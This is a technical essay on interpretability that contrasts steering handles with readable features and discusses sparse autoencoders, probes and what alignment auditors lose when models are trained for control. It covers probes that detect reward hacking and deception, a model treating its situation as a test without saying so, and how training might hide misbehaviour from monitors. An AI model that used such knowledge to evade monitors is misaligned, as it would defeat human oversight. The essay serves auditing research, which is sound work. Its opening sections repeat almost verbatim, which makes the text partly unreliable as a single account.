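# Training model internals for control rather than legibility, and what auditors lose

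## Control handles, readable units and what an audit asks of them

Interpretability research studies which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and how those quantities bear on its behaviour. Engineers use it to find handles, which are internal quantities they can change in order to change what the model does. Auditors, who search models for unwanted or undisclosed tendencies, use it to find quantities they can read to explain what a model is computing and why. Both groups use largely the same tools, but the best handles are often not the easiest quantities to read.

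Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to drop a correct answer because the user objects to it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to OLMo 3, an open language model, challenged its answers and counted how often it changed them. They then pushed the model's internal state along a direction built from pairs of replies, one giving in to the user and one holding firm. Depending on how hard they pushed, the share of changed answers ranged from 90% down to 0%, while a random direction only lowered it to 43%. The sycophancy direction therefore works as a control handle. But when they showed another language model the pieces of text on which the direction registered most strongly, without telling it where the direction came from, most of its descriptions were about formatting, boilerplate and the boundaries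 of passages. Descriptions to do with agreement appeared only in the first eight layers.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example of the reverse. One internal unit of Google's Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" so consistently that it is easy to label, but amplifying it does nothing useful. At low and medium strength, the model continues "She saw" with a woman in the distance or a teacher, much as it might have anyway. At high strength, it just repeats "school".

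The claim that nobody can read the sycophancy direction needs qualifying. Fel and colleagues tried to read it and failed, but they know what they built it from. A direction that is unreadable with one tool may also be readable with a newer one. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates whatever direction they supply. Given eight such texts, a judge model picked the right concept out of ten candidates about 96% of the time for directions built by averaging, as the sycophancy direction was, and 84% of the time for directions trained on preference data. With texts found by the older method, searching a large corpus, the figures were 61% and 51%. Picking from ten candidates is easier than naming a concept without options, however, and they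 worked on a different model, Qwen3.6-27B.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers, often thousands of numbers long. A direction is a unit vector v in the same space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The dot product of an activation x with v measures how far x extends along v, and researchers usually treat this as the amount of the concept present.

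There are two common ways to find a direction for a concept one can already name. The difference of means is the average of activations with the concept minus the average of activations without it. The other method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activations whether the concept is present. In a linear probe, the learned weights themselves form a direction, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes using the weights of sycophancy probes this way, first to detect and then to intervene. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe can only find a concept somebody already thought to look for, and that it picks up correlation, so it can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the output.

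Steering means adding a direction v to the activations x while the model runs, replacing x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. A direction can also be removed by subtracting the part of x that lies along v. A direction is called a handle if adding or removing it changes behaviour predictably. Legibility is a separate property that measures how well a person, or a model standing in for one, can describe what an internal unit represents and then check that description against new examples.

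Probes and differences of means yield one direction per named concept, while a dictionary supplies thousands of unnamed directions at once, chosen so that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The standard way to learn a dictionary is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a model's stored activations. Each entry in the dictionary, such as Gemma's "primary" unit, is called a feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, in which the encoder half detects and the decoder half generates. This view is useful because people nearly always label a feature by looking at what activates the encoder, and then steer with the decoder.

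### What the SAE loss contains

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list h of non-negative numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. The decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the standard loss as

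L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of h, so every active feature increases the loss, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries.

This formula uses sparsity as a proxy for human readability, in the hope that if only a few features are active at a time, each will mean something simple. Sharkey and colleagues consider it a poor proxy, and a small calculation shows how it can fail. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "begins with e" and another for "elephant", represented by unit directions at right angles, and the word "elephant" produces an activation equal to their sum. Using both features at strength 1 adds 2λ to the loss. A single merged feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength √2 and adds only about 1.41λ, so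 the loss is lower. After the merger, the first feature fires on words beginning with e, except "elephant", so its obvious label is wrong in a way that a quick look at examples will probably miss. Researchers call this feature absorption.

The loss doesn't measure control either. One can compute it entirely from stored activations, without running the model's later layers, so a feature that has no effect on those layers counts as much as one they depend on. When Wang and colleagues amplified features one at a time, across 90 SAEs on three language models, most barely changed the model's confidence in its next token. A small squared error also doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction preserves what the model needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as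 well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

So when an SAE feature turns out to be readable or to steer the model, that is a finding about the feature, which might have had neither property. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) similarly argues that a label based on the inputs that activate a feature can show what the feature appears to represent, but not how changing it will affect the rest of the model.

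### Four jobs for an auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) define alignment auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". Much of this work needs no access to internals, since an auditor can learn a lot by talking to the model and reading its written reasoning. This may not stay true. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards monitoring and investigating misbehaviour.

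What an auditor wants from internals depends on the job, and there are at least four.

The most ambitious audit task is discovery, which means finding a goal that nobody has named. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) separate tasks where the concept is an input ("make the output less sycophantic") from tasks where it is an output ("which concepts predict this behaviour?"). They argue that the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from the first kind of task and the promising results from the second. Discovery requires a large number of legible units because the auditor does not know in advance which one matters, so a handle that gives strong control but has no description is close to useless for this task.

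As an alternative to dictionaries, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the text pointed to cases where the model treated its situation as a test but did not say so in its output. Training rewarded only reconstruction, as SAE training largely does, so the researchers again had to check legibility afterwards. They backed up the audit findings with independent methods.

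Confirming a suspicion takes less legibility than discovery, since the auditor has a hypothesis and perhaps a handful of units to examine. But the auditor still has to establish that a unit stands for the suspected goal and not for something that merely accompanies it. Intervening on the unit helps, because it tests causation where a probe tests correlation, but it doesn't fully establish what the unit represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small pushes, steering along a vector v changes the output by roughly αJv, where α is the size of the push and J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each number in the activation. If another vector u has no effect downstream, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, and v + u steers just as well as v while pointing in a different direction.

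In their experiments on a Llama model, two sentiment directions built in different ways were partly opposed (a cosine of −0.54), yet the outputs they produced scored nearly alike. I would put more weight on the algebra than on that comparison, since two directions that had very little effect would also score alike.

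## Control handles, readable units and what an audit asks of them

Interpretability research studies which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and how those quantities affect its behaviour. Engineers use it to find handles, which are internal quantities they can change in order to change what the model does. Auditors, who search models for unwanted or undisclosed tendencies, use it to find readings that explain what a model is computing and why. Both groups use largely the same tools, but the best handles are often not the easiest quantities to read.

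Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to drop a correct answer because the user objects to it. They gave exam questions to OLMo 3, an open language model, challenged its answers and counted how often it changed them. They then pushed the model's internal state along a direction built from pairs of replies, one giving in to the user and one holding firm. Depending on how they pushed, the share of changed answers ranged from 90% down to 0%, while a random direction only lowered it to 43%. The direction therefore works as a control handle, but its link to sycophancy was hard to recognize from the text on which it registered most strongly. Another language model was given that text without being told where the direction came from, and most of its descriptions concerned formatting,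 boilerplate and the boundaries of passages. Its descriptions mentioned agreement only in the first eight layers.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example of the reverse. One internal unit of Google's Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" consistently enough that anyone could label it, but amplifying it does nothing useful. At low and medium strength, the model continues "She saw" with a woman in the distance or a teacher, much as it might have without amplification. At high strength, it repeats "school" over and over.

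The attempt to read the sycophancy direction failed, but Fel and colleagues know what they built it from, and a newer tool may be able to read it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates any direction they supply. From eight such texts, a judge model picked the right concept out of ten candidates about 96% of the time for directions built by averaging, the method behind the sycophancy direction, and 84% of the time for directions trained on preference data. The older approach, searching a large corpus for suitable texts, gave 61% and 51%. However, picking from ten candidates is easier than naming a concept without any, and these tests used a different model, Qwen3.6-27B.

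### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. A direction is a unit vector v in the same space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The dot product of an activation x with v measures how far x extends along v, which researchers usually assume shows how much of the concept is present.

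There are two common ways to find a direction for a concept one can already name. The difference of means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. The other method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activations whether the concept is present. A linear probe's learned weights form a direction, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes using the weights of sycophancy probes as directions, first to detect sycophancy and then to intervene. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe can only find a concept somebody already thought to look for, and that it detects correlation, so it can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the output.

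Steering means adding a direction v to the activations x while the model runs, replacing x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. A direction can also be removed by subtracting the part of x that lies along v. A direction is called a handle when adding or removing it changes behaviour predictably. Legibility is a separate property. It is how well a person, or a model standing in for one, can say what an internal unit represents and then check that description.

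Probes and differences of means yield one direction per named concept, while a dictionary supplies thousands of unlabeled directions at once. These directions, called features, are learned so that each activation can be written as a sum of only a few of them. Gemma's "primary" unit is one such feature. The standard way to learn a dictionary is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a model's activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, in which the encoder detects and the decoder generates. This view is useful because people usually label a feature by looking at what activates the encoder, then steer with the decoder.

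### What the SAE loss contains

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list h of non-negative numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. The decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the standard loss as

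L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty that sums the entries of h, so every active feature adds to the loss, and λ sets how much. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries.

This formula doesn't directly measure whether a person can understand the features. It uses sparsity as a proxy, in the hope that if only a few features are active at a time, each will mean something simple. Sharkey and colleagues consider it a poor proxy, and a small calculation shows how it can fail. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "begins with e" and another for "elephant", represented by two unit directions at right angles, and the word "elephant" produces an activation equal to their sum. Using both features at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single merged feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation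 at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favours the merged feature. The "begins with e" feature then fires on words beginning with e, except "elephant", so its obvious label is wrong, and someone who looks quickly at examples will probably miss the error. Researchers call this feature absorption.

The formula also has no term for control. The loss can be computed from stored activations without running the model's later layers, so a feature that doesn't affect those layers counts as much as one they depend on. When Wang and colleagues amplified features one at a time, across 90 SAEs on three language models, most features barely changed the model's confidence in its next token. A small squared error also doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction keeps what the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from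 a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Each SAE feature has to be tested separately for readability and for steering, because a feature that passes one test may fail the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes a similar point about labels: the inputs that activate a feature can show what it appears to represent, but not how changing it will affect the rest of the model.

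### Four jobs for an auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, define alignment auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". Auditors can do much of this work without access to internals, by talking to the model and reading its written reasoning, though this may not last. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to decompose models completely to monitoring them and investigating misbehaviour.

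What an auditor needs from a model's internals depends on the task. The most ambitious task is discovery, which means finding a goal that nobody has named. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where a concept is the input ("make the output more sycophantic") from tasks where it is the output ("which concepts predict this?"). They argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been disappointing for acting on known concepts but good at finding unknown ones. For discovery, a powerful control handle is nearly useless without a description, and a great many units must be legible because the auditor does not know in advance which one matters.

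Researchers can also use tools other than dictionaries for discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the texts pointed to cases where the model represented its situation as a test but did not write this in its output. Training rewarded reconstruction but did not explicitly reward readable or faithful text, so here too the researchers had to check legibility afterwards. They corroborated the audit findings with independent methods.

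Confirming a suspicion in this way is a separate task from discovery. It requires less legibility, because the auditor already has a hypothesis and perhaps a handful of units to examine. It still requires some, because the auditor has to establish that a unit represents the suspected goal and not something that merely accompanies it. Intervening on the unit helps, because it tests causation where a probe tests correlation, but it doesn't settle what the unit represents.

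Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that different vectors can steer a model equally well. For small pushes, steering along v changes the output by roughly αJv, where α is the size of the push and J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each number in the activation. If another vector u has no effect downstream, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, and v + u steers as well as v while pointing in a different direction. In their experiments, two sentiment directions built by different methods in a Llama model had a cosine of −0.54, meaning that they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the outputs scored nearly alike. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two directions that both did very little would also score alike. The algebra is also a first-order approximation and requires vectors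 like u to exist, which is plausible in a large model. If it holds, successful steering shows that a control handle works but doesn't establish what it represents.

Monitoring is less demanding. The auditor names the concept beforehand and wants an alarm when it appears. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation probes at the bottom layer and a reviewing model and an investigating agent above them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its score instead of doing its task. A monitor needs a score that keeps tracking the concept, which the auditor can test on labelled examples. The monitor doesn't have to steer the model, and nobody has to describe everything it responds to. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a detector would help catch deception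 even if it couldn't distinguish a model that is deceiving from one that is recognizing deception.

Eliciting behaviour by intervening is the only job for which a working handle is enough. One of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent returns two replies to each question, the model's normal reply and one steered along a direction computed from honest and dishonest responses. The auditor reads the replies, so it doesn't need to interpret the direction. But a steered model can produce a confession to something it would never do, so the auditor has to treat the steered reply as a lead and confirm it.

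### Changing the dictionary and changing the model

Engineers who want better handles can optimize two quite different things. They can choose or train the directions, picking features that steer well or adding a term to the SAE loss that rewards effects on the output. Or they can train the model itself, with its own internals as part of the training signal. Fel and colleagues write the objective for this as

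L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, R is the ordinary task objective and ω is a penalty computed from internal representations, for instance on how far the output depends on a sycophancy direction. In the SAE loss, x is fixed data and only the dictionary moves. In this one the activations depend on θ, so training moves x.

The difference matters a lot to an auditor, because a dictionary tuned for steering may be hard to read but leaves the model unchanged, so the auditor can train another dictionary on the same activations. This requires access to the activations. It also takes money, because a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, as Sharkey and colleagues note. An outside auditor who receives only the developer's dictionary could therefore struggle in practice, even though no evidence has been lost.

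Steering a deployed model belongs in the same category, because it leaves the weights unchanged and anyone with access can switch it off.

After training, the earlier version of the model is available only if the developer kept it, and it is no longer the version in use. A new dictionary or probe will describe the changed model. If training has moved a concept to another direction, a new probe might find it. If training has removed both the concept and the behaviour, as the developer intended, there may be nothing left to find. The bad case is a model that keeps the behaviour while the signs of it become harder to read.

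How much an auditor loses when people optimize for control depends on what they optimize. For dictionaries and directions, the loss depends on how much legibility and control trade off, and on whether the auditor has the resources for a second set of tools. For models, it depends on how training changes the evidence itself, and on which of the four jobs the auditor still has to do.

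## Why the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that controls it

Researchers who find a direction that predicts a behaviour often try to use it for steering, with mixed success. The features that predict a behaviour are often different from the ones that steer it, which *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from Wattenberg and Viégas. Some of this discrepancy would occur even in a very simple model with perfect measurements, because detecting a concept and changing it are different geometric problems.

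### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. A concept c equals +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, each half the time, and the activation is

x₁ = c + n,  x₂ = n

where n averages zero and is unrelated to c. For anyone looking for the concept, n is noise, but it could be something else the model keeps track of, such as the length of the user's message.

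The best detector subtracts x₂ from x₁, which recovers c exactly. Its direction is (1, −1), scaled to unit length. x₂ alone contains no information about the concept, but it gets as much weight as x₁ because subtracting it cancels the noise. The average activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along x₁ alone. The angle between this direction and the detector is 45 degrees.

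Now suppose an engineer wants to switch the concept on. Adding (2, 0) to an activation with c = −1 gives exactly the activation the model would have had with c = +1. Adding (1, −1) also moves the detector's score from −1 to +1, but it lowers x₂ by 1, so it switches the concept on and reduces n by 1. If n stands for message length, the later layers then receive an activation that represents a shorter message.

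A direction that detects a concept perfectly can still give no control over the output. If the later layers use only the sum x₁ + x₂, which equals c + 2n, the output depends on the concept c. But steering along the detecting direction, (1, −1), has no effect at any strength because it leaves the sum unchanged.

Using the detector to remove the concept fails in a similar way. If the engineer subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the detector, both coordinates become c/2 + n. The detector's score is then zero on every input, so the removal appears to have worked, but both coordinates still depend on c. Subtracting the part along the difference of means instead leaves (0, n), which does not depend on c.

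The difference of means is a worse detector, though. Projecting onto it gives c + n, and if n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of c + n matches the sign of c only 69% of the time.

### The general rule

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) worked out the general case for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They worried about people reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain does something. A channel with a large weight may carry no signal, so a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue.

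Let Δ be the difference of means and Σ the covariance of the noise, a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The best linear detector, in the least-squares sense, is then

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

The inverse covariance lowers the weight on noisy directions and uses correlated coordinates to cancel noise. (In the example above, both coordinates contain the same n, so the noise covariance has no inverse. The covariance of the whole activation does have one, and it gives (1, −1) exactly. When both inverses exist, they yield the same direction.)

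In one example from Haufe and colleagues, the means of two groups differ only in x₁, and the noise in x₁ and x₂ is negatively correlated. The best detector is (1, 2), which gives x₂ twice as much weight as x₁ even though x₂ contains no information about the groups. This detector has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone, and its direction is 63 degrees away from the difference of means.

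They call the detector a filter and the direction in which the data move a pattern. Their main theorem shows how to convert one into the other. For a single concept, multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. An engineer who has only a probe can use this to get a better candidate direction for steering.

The filter and the pattern point in the same direction when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every dimension. More generally, they do so whenever Σ rescales Δ without turning it. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real neuroimaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

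The difference of means also has weaknesses as a direction for controlling a concept. It matches the pattern only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to compute the means. If the sycophantic replies in a dataset are also longer, the direction will include length. Even a correct pattern only describes how activations move when the concept changes, and the effect on the output depends on how later layers process that movement.

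### The direction test on Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues tested how much the choice of direction matters for control. They used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, which a classifier must sort by type of bird. In their training set the background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could get every training label right from the background alone. They wanted to prevent this by penalizing the classifier for depending on a background direction.

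They put the classifier on top of DINOv2, a vision model whose weights they froze so the penalty could not change the activations. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the direction. They found the direction using a separate balanced set of images showing the same birds on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handled worst.

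Penalizing the difference of means gave about 90% accuracy for both linear and nonlinear classifiers. Penalizing the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images gave about 80%. With small random changes to the directions, accuracy fell as the direction moved away from the difference of means.

Fel and colleagues also give a formula that helps explain the gap. For a unit direction v, let R² be the squared correlation between the concept and the projection onto v, and let V be the variance of the activations along v. The best detector maximizes R² alone. The difference of means, Δ, maximizes R² × V, which equals (v·Δ)²/4 and so is largest when v points along Δ. The difference of means therefore favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and Fel and colleagues argue that a classifier would otherwise use these directions. A penalty on a low-variance direction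 leaves them available to the classifier.

To check this, they maximized R² × V^γ for different values of γ. At γ = 0 (the pure detector), worst-group accuracy was only 61% for the linear classifier and 63% for the nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between γ = 1 (the difference of means) and γ = 2, then fell as variance dominated. The nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than with the difference of means.

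The difference of means is therefore one of several good choices. The results show more clearly that the direction that best detects the concept is a poor choice. The experiment used a single image dataset and tested a training penalty rather than steering, but the result matches the geometric prediction.

### Input features and output features

The same distinction applies inside a sparse autoencoder, where Fel and colleagues treat each feature's encoder weights as a filter and its decoder direction as a pattern. The two match only if all the dictionary's directions are at right angles, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Feature absorption, for example, makes them differ because it shifts the encoder weights but not the decoder direction. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to control it.

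Steering also depends on which feature is chosen. Arad and colleagues divide features into input features, which track patterns in the text the model receives, and output features, which change the text it produces. The "primary" unit, which was easy to label but useless for steering, is an input feature.

They score each feature on both counts. The starting point is the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's own output matrix to see which tokens it favours. Applied to a feature's decoder direction, it gives a list of 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and look at the best-placed token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size |V|, the score is

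(1 − r/|V|) × p

minus the same quantity without amplification.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. A feature for hair in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, the hair feature makes the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess.

In a random sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, features typically had high input scores in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those often had odd effects. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", apparently because that word often follows "contact".

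Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better on AxBench, a steering benchmark. That gain is relative to the SAE scores originally published with AxBench. Their own run without the filter already beat those scores, and the gain over that run is smaller, from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 in both cases.

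Bhalla and colleagues also found that closeness to the output helps. They edited activations in four language models using the logit lens, SAEs and probes. The logit lens worked best for simple, concrete concepts. They suggest that the probes had learned spurious correlations and that many SAE labels were wrong. Prompting kept the text more coherent than any of these edits.

The list of tokens an output feature promotes describes its effect. It is harder to see when the feature becomes active, because the text that activates it may have little to do with that list. An auditor who wants to know when a model misbehaves needs to know what activates these features. Both scores are also based on individual tokens, so a feature that isn't tied to particular words, such as one for giving in to the user, could score low on both and still matter.

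### Why activation data cannot settle the question

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that recorded activations cannot, in general, be used to predict which features will steer. In one of their examples, x₁ and x₂ are equal on every prompt, but the output depends only on x₂. A regression on x₁ predicts the output perfectly and implies that adding 1 to x₁ will raise the output by 1, but doing so has no effect. No number of ordinary prompts would reveal this, because x₁ changes without x₂ only when somebody steers.

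The missing information is in the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. Guo and colleagues calculate what they call an intervention's attribution by multiplying the gradient by the planned change and averaging over prompts, which takes one backward pass per prompt. They compared attribution with predictions from linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, using features selected by a statistical importance score.

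The attribution was typically 3 to 5% of the size the probe implied. When single features were removed, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in the output in 91 to 97% of cases with a non-zero effect, and the probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe's figure is below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature active only earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

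The two approaches also choose different features. Among features already selected by the importance score, attribution ranked the one with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons. The importance score did so in 3, and the size of the probe coefficient in 1. These comparisons used a steering strength equal to the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the gradient also predicted steering effects poorly, so an engineer who steers that strongly has to run the intervention and measure the effect.

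### Features with no fixed effect

All of this assumes that a feature's effect has a consistent direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests that assumption by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and checking whether the scores of the possible next tokens change in the same way each time. The experiments cover three types of SAE at one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

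The paper distinguishes value-like features, which go with stable facts such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which go with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction, and about a fifth had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of the 239 pointer-like features, 3 had a single consistent direction.

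The pointer-like features still matter to the model's computation. In one SAE, removing nine of them together cut the model's accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 94% on average. Their effects vary because copying a word has to raise that word's score, and the word may be "apple" in one input and "car" in another. The criteria for a consistent direction are strict, and many features fitted none of the paper's categories, so the exact proportions could change with other thresholds or models. But a feature can clearly be important to a computation without being usable for control, and an engineer selecting features for control would discard it.

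### How far selection for control moves away from detection

An engineer who keeps the directions that steer best will tend to drop the best detectors, even if nobody intends to hide anything. This happens because noise in the activations is correlated and because later layers use only some of what the activations contain. The directions that remain can steer well but detect the concept poorly, as the difference of means did in the two-coordinate example.

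The size of the gap depends on the concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. For output format (whether the model wraps its JSON in markdown), the angle is close to 0 degrees, so the same direction can be used for both. For hallucination (whether the model invents an answer or declines when asked about something that doesn't exist), it is about 83 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle, so 83 degrees is a small overlap, but more than chance would usually produce. Rotating the steering direction partly closes the gap, and the pattern holds across three model families.

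The same paper gives refusal as a case where one direction both detects and controls a behavior. Earlier work had found that the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts separates the two, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. The paper suggests that hallucination is harder because it is entangled with what the model knows, whereas format is a simple choice about how to present an answer.

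An auditor can often recover a lost detector if the model itself has not changed. The theorem of Haufe and colleagues also works in reverse. If the control direction is a true difference of means, multiplying it by the inverse covariance of the model's activations gives the best linear detector. This requires a large sample of activations but no new labels. If an engineer found the control direction through its effect on the output, the conversion is not guaranteed to work, and the auditor needs labelled examples to train a new probe.

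## Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Engineers often pick SAEs for steering because people can read their features. If the most readable dictionaries also steered best, developers could use one dictionary for both reading and steering, and auditors would lose little when developers optimized for steering. Wang and colleagues scored 90 dictionaries on readability and steering and found a weak positive link between the two. They report that the link disappears once they select the features that steer best, but their data don't show that those features are hard to read.

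### How researchers score readability

Interpreting thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a language model instead. Wang and colleagues followed the procedure in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. For each feature, they collected passages 21 tokens long. A judge model received 15 passages on which the feature was active, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a short description of the feature. It then received 14 new, unmarked passages and used the description to predict which ones would activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is the share of these 14 passages that the judge classified correctly.

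Four of the 14 passages come from places where the feature is active, and the other ten are random. If the feature happens to be inactive on all ten, a judge that always answers "none" still scores 10/14, or 0.71. So for many features, only scores between about 0.7 and 1 are informative. A dictionary's score is the average over 100 randomly chosen features.

### How AxBench scores steering

The steering score comes from *AxBench* by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of controlling a model's output. The steered model responds to ordinary instructions, and a judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

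score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

In one rated example from *Steering LLMs?*, a model steered with an alcohol feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency. Its score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. Another model, steered with a China feature, was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and answered with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction. The ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0, so a feature gets no credit if it makes the model ignore the question.

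Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths for each feature on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five others. They gave the judge the description from the interpretability test as the concept to look for, so the two scores are not independent. A wrong description lowers both, because the judge looks for a concept that the feature doesn't produce. A vague description lowers the interpretability score because it makes the feature's activity hard to predict, but it also makes the concept easy to find in almost any text.

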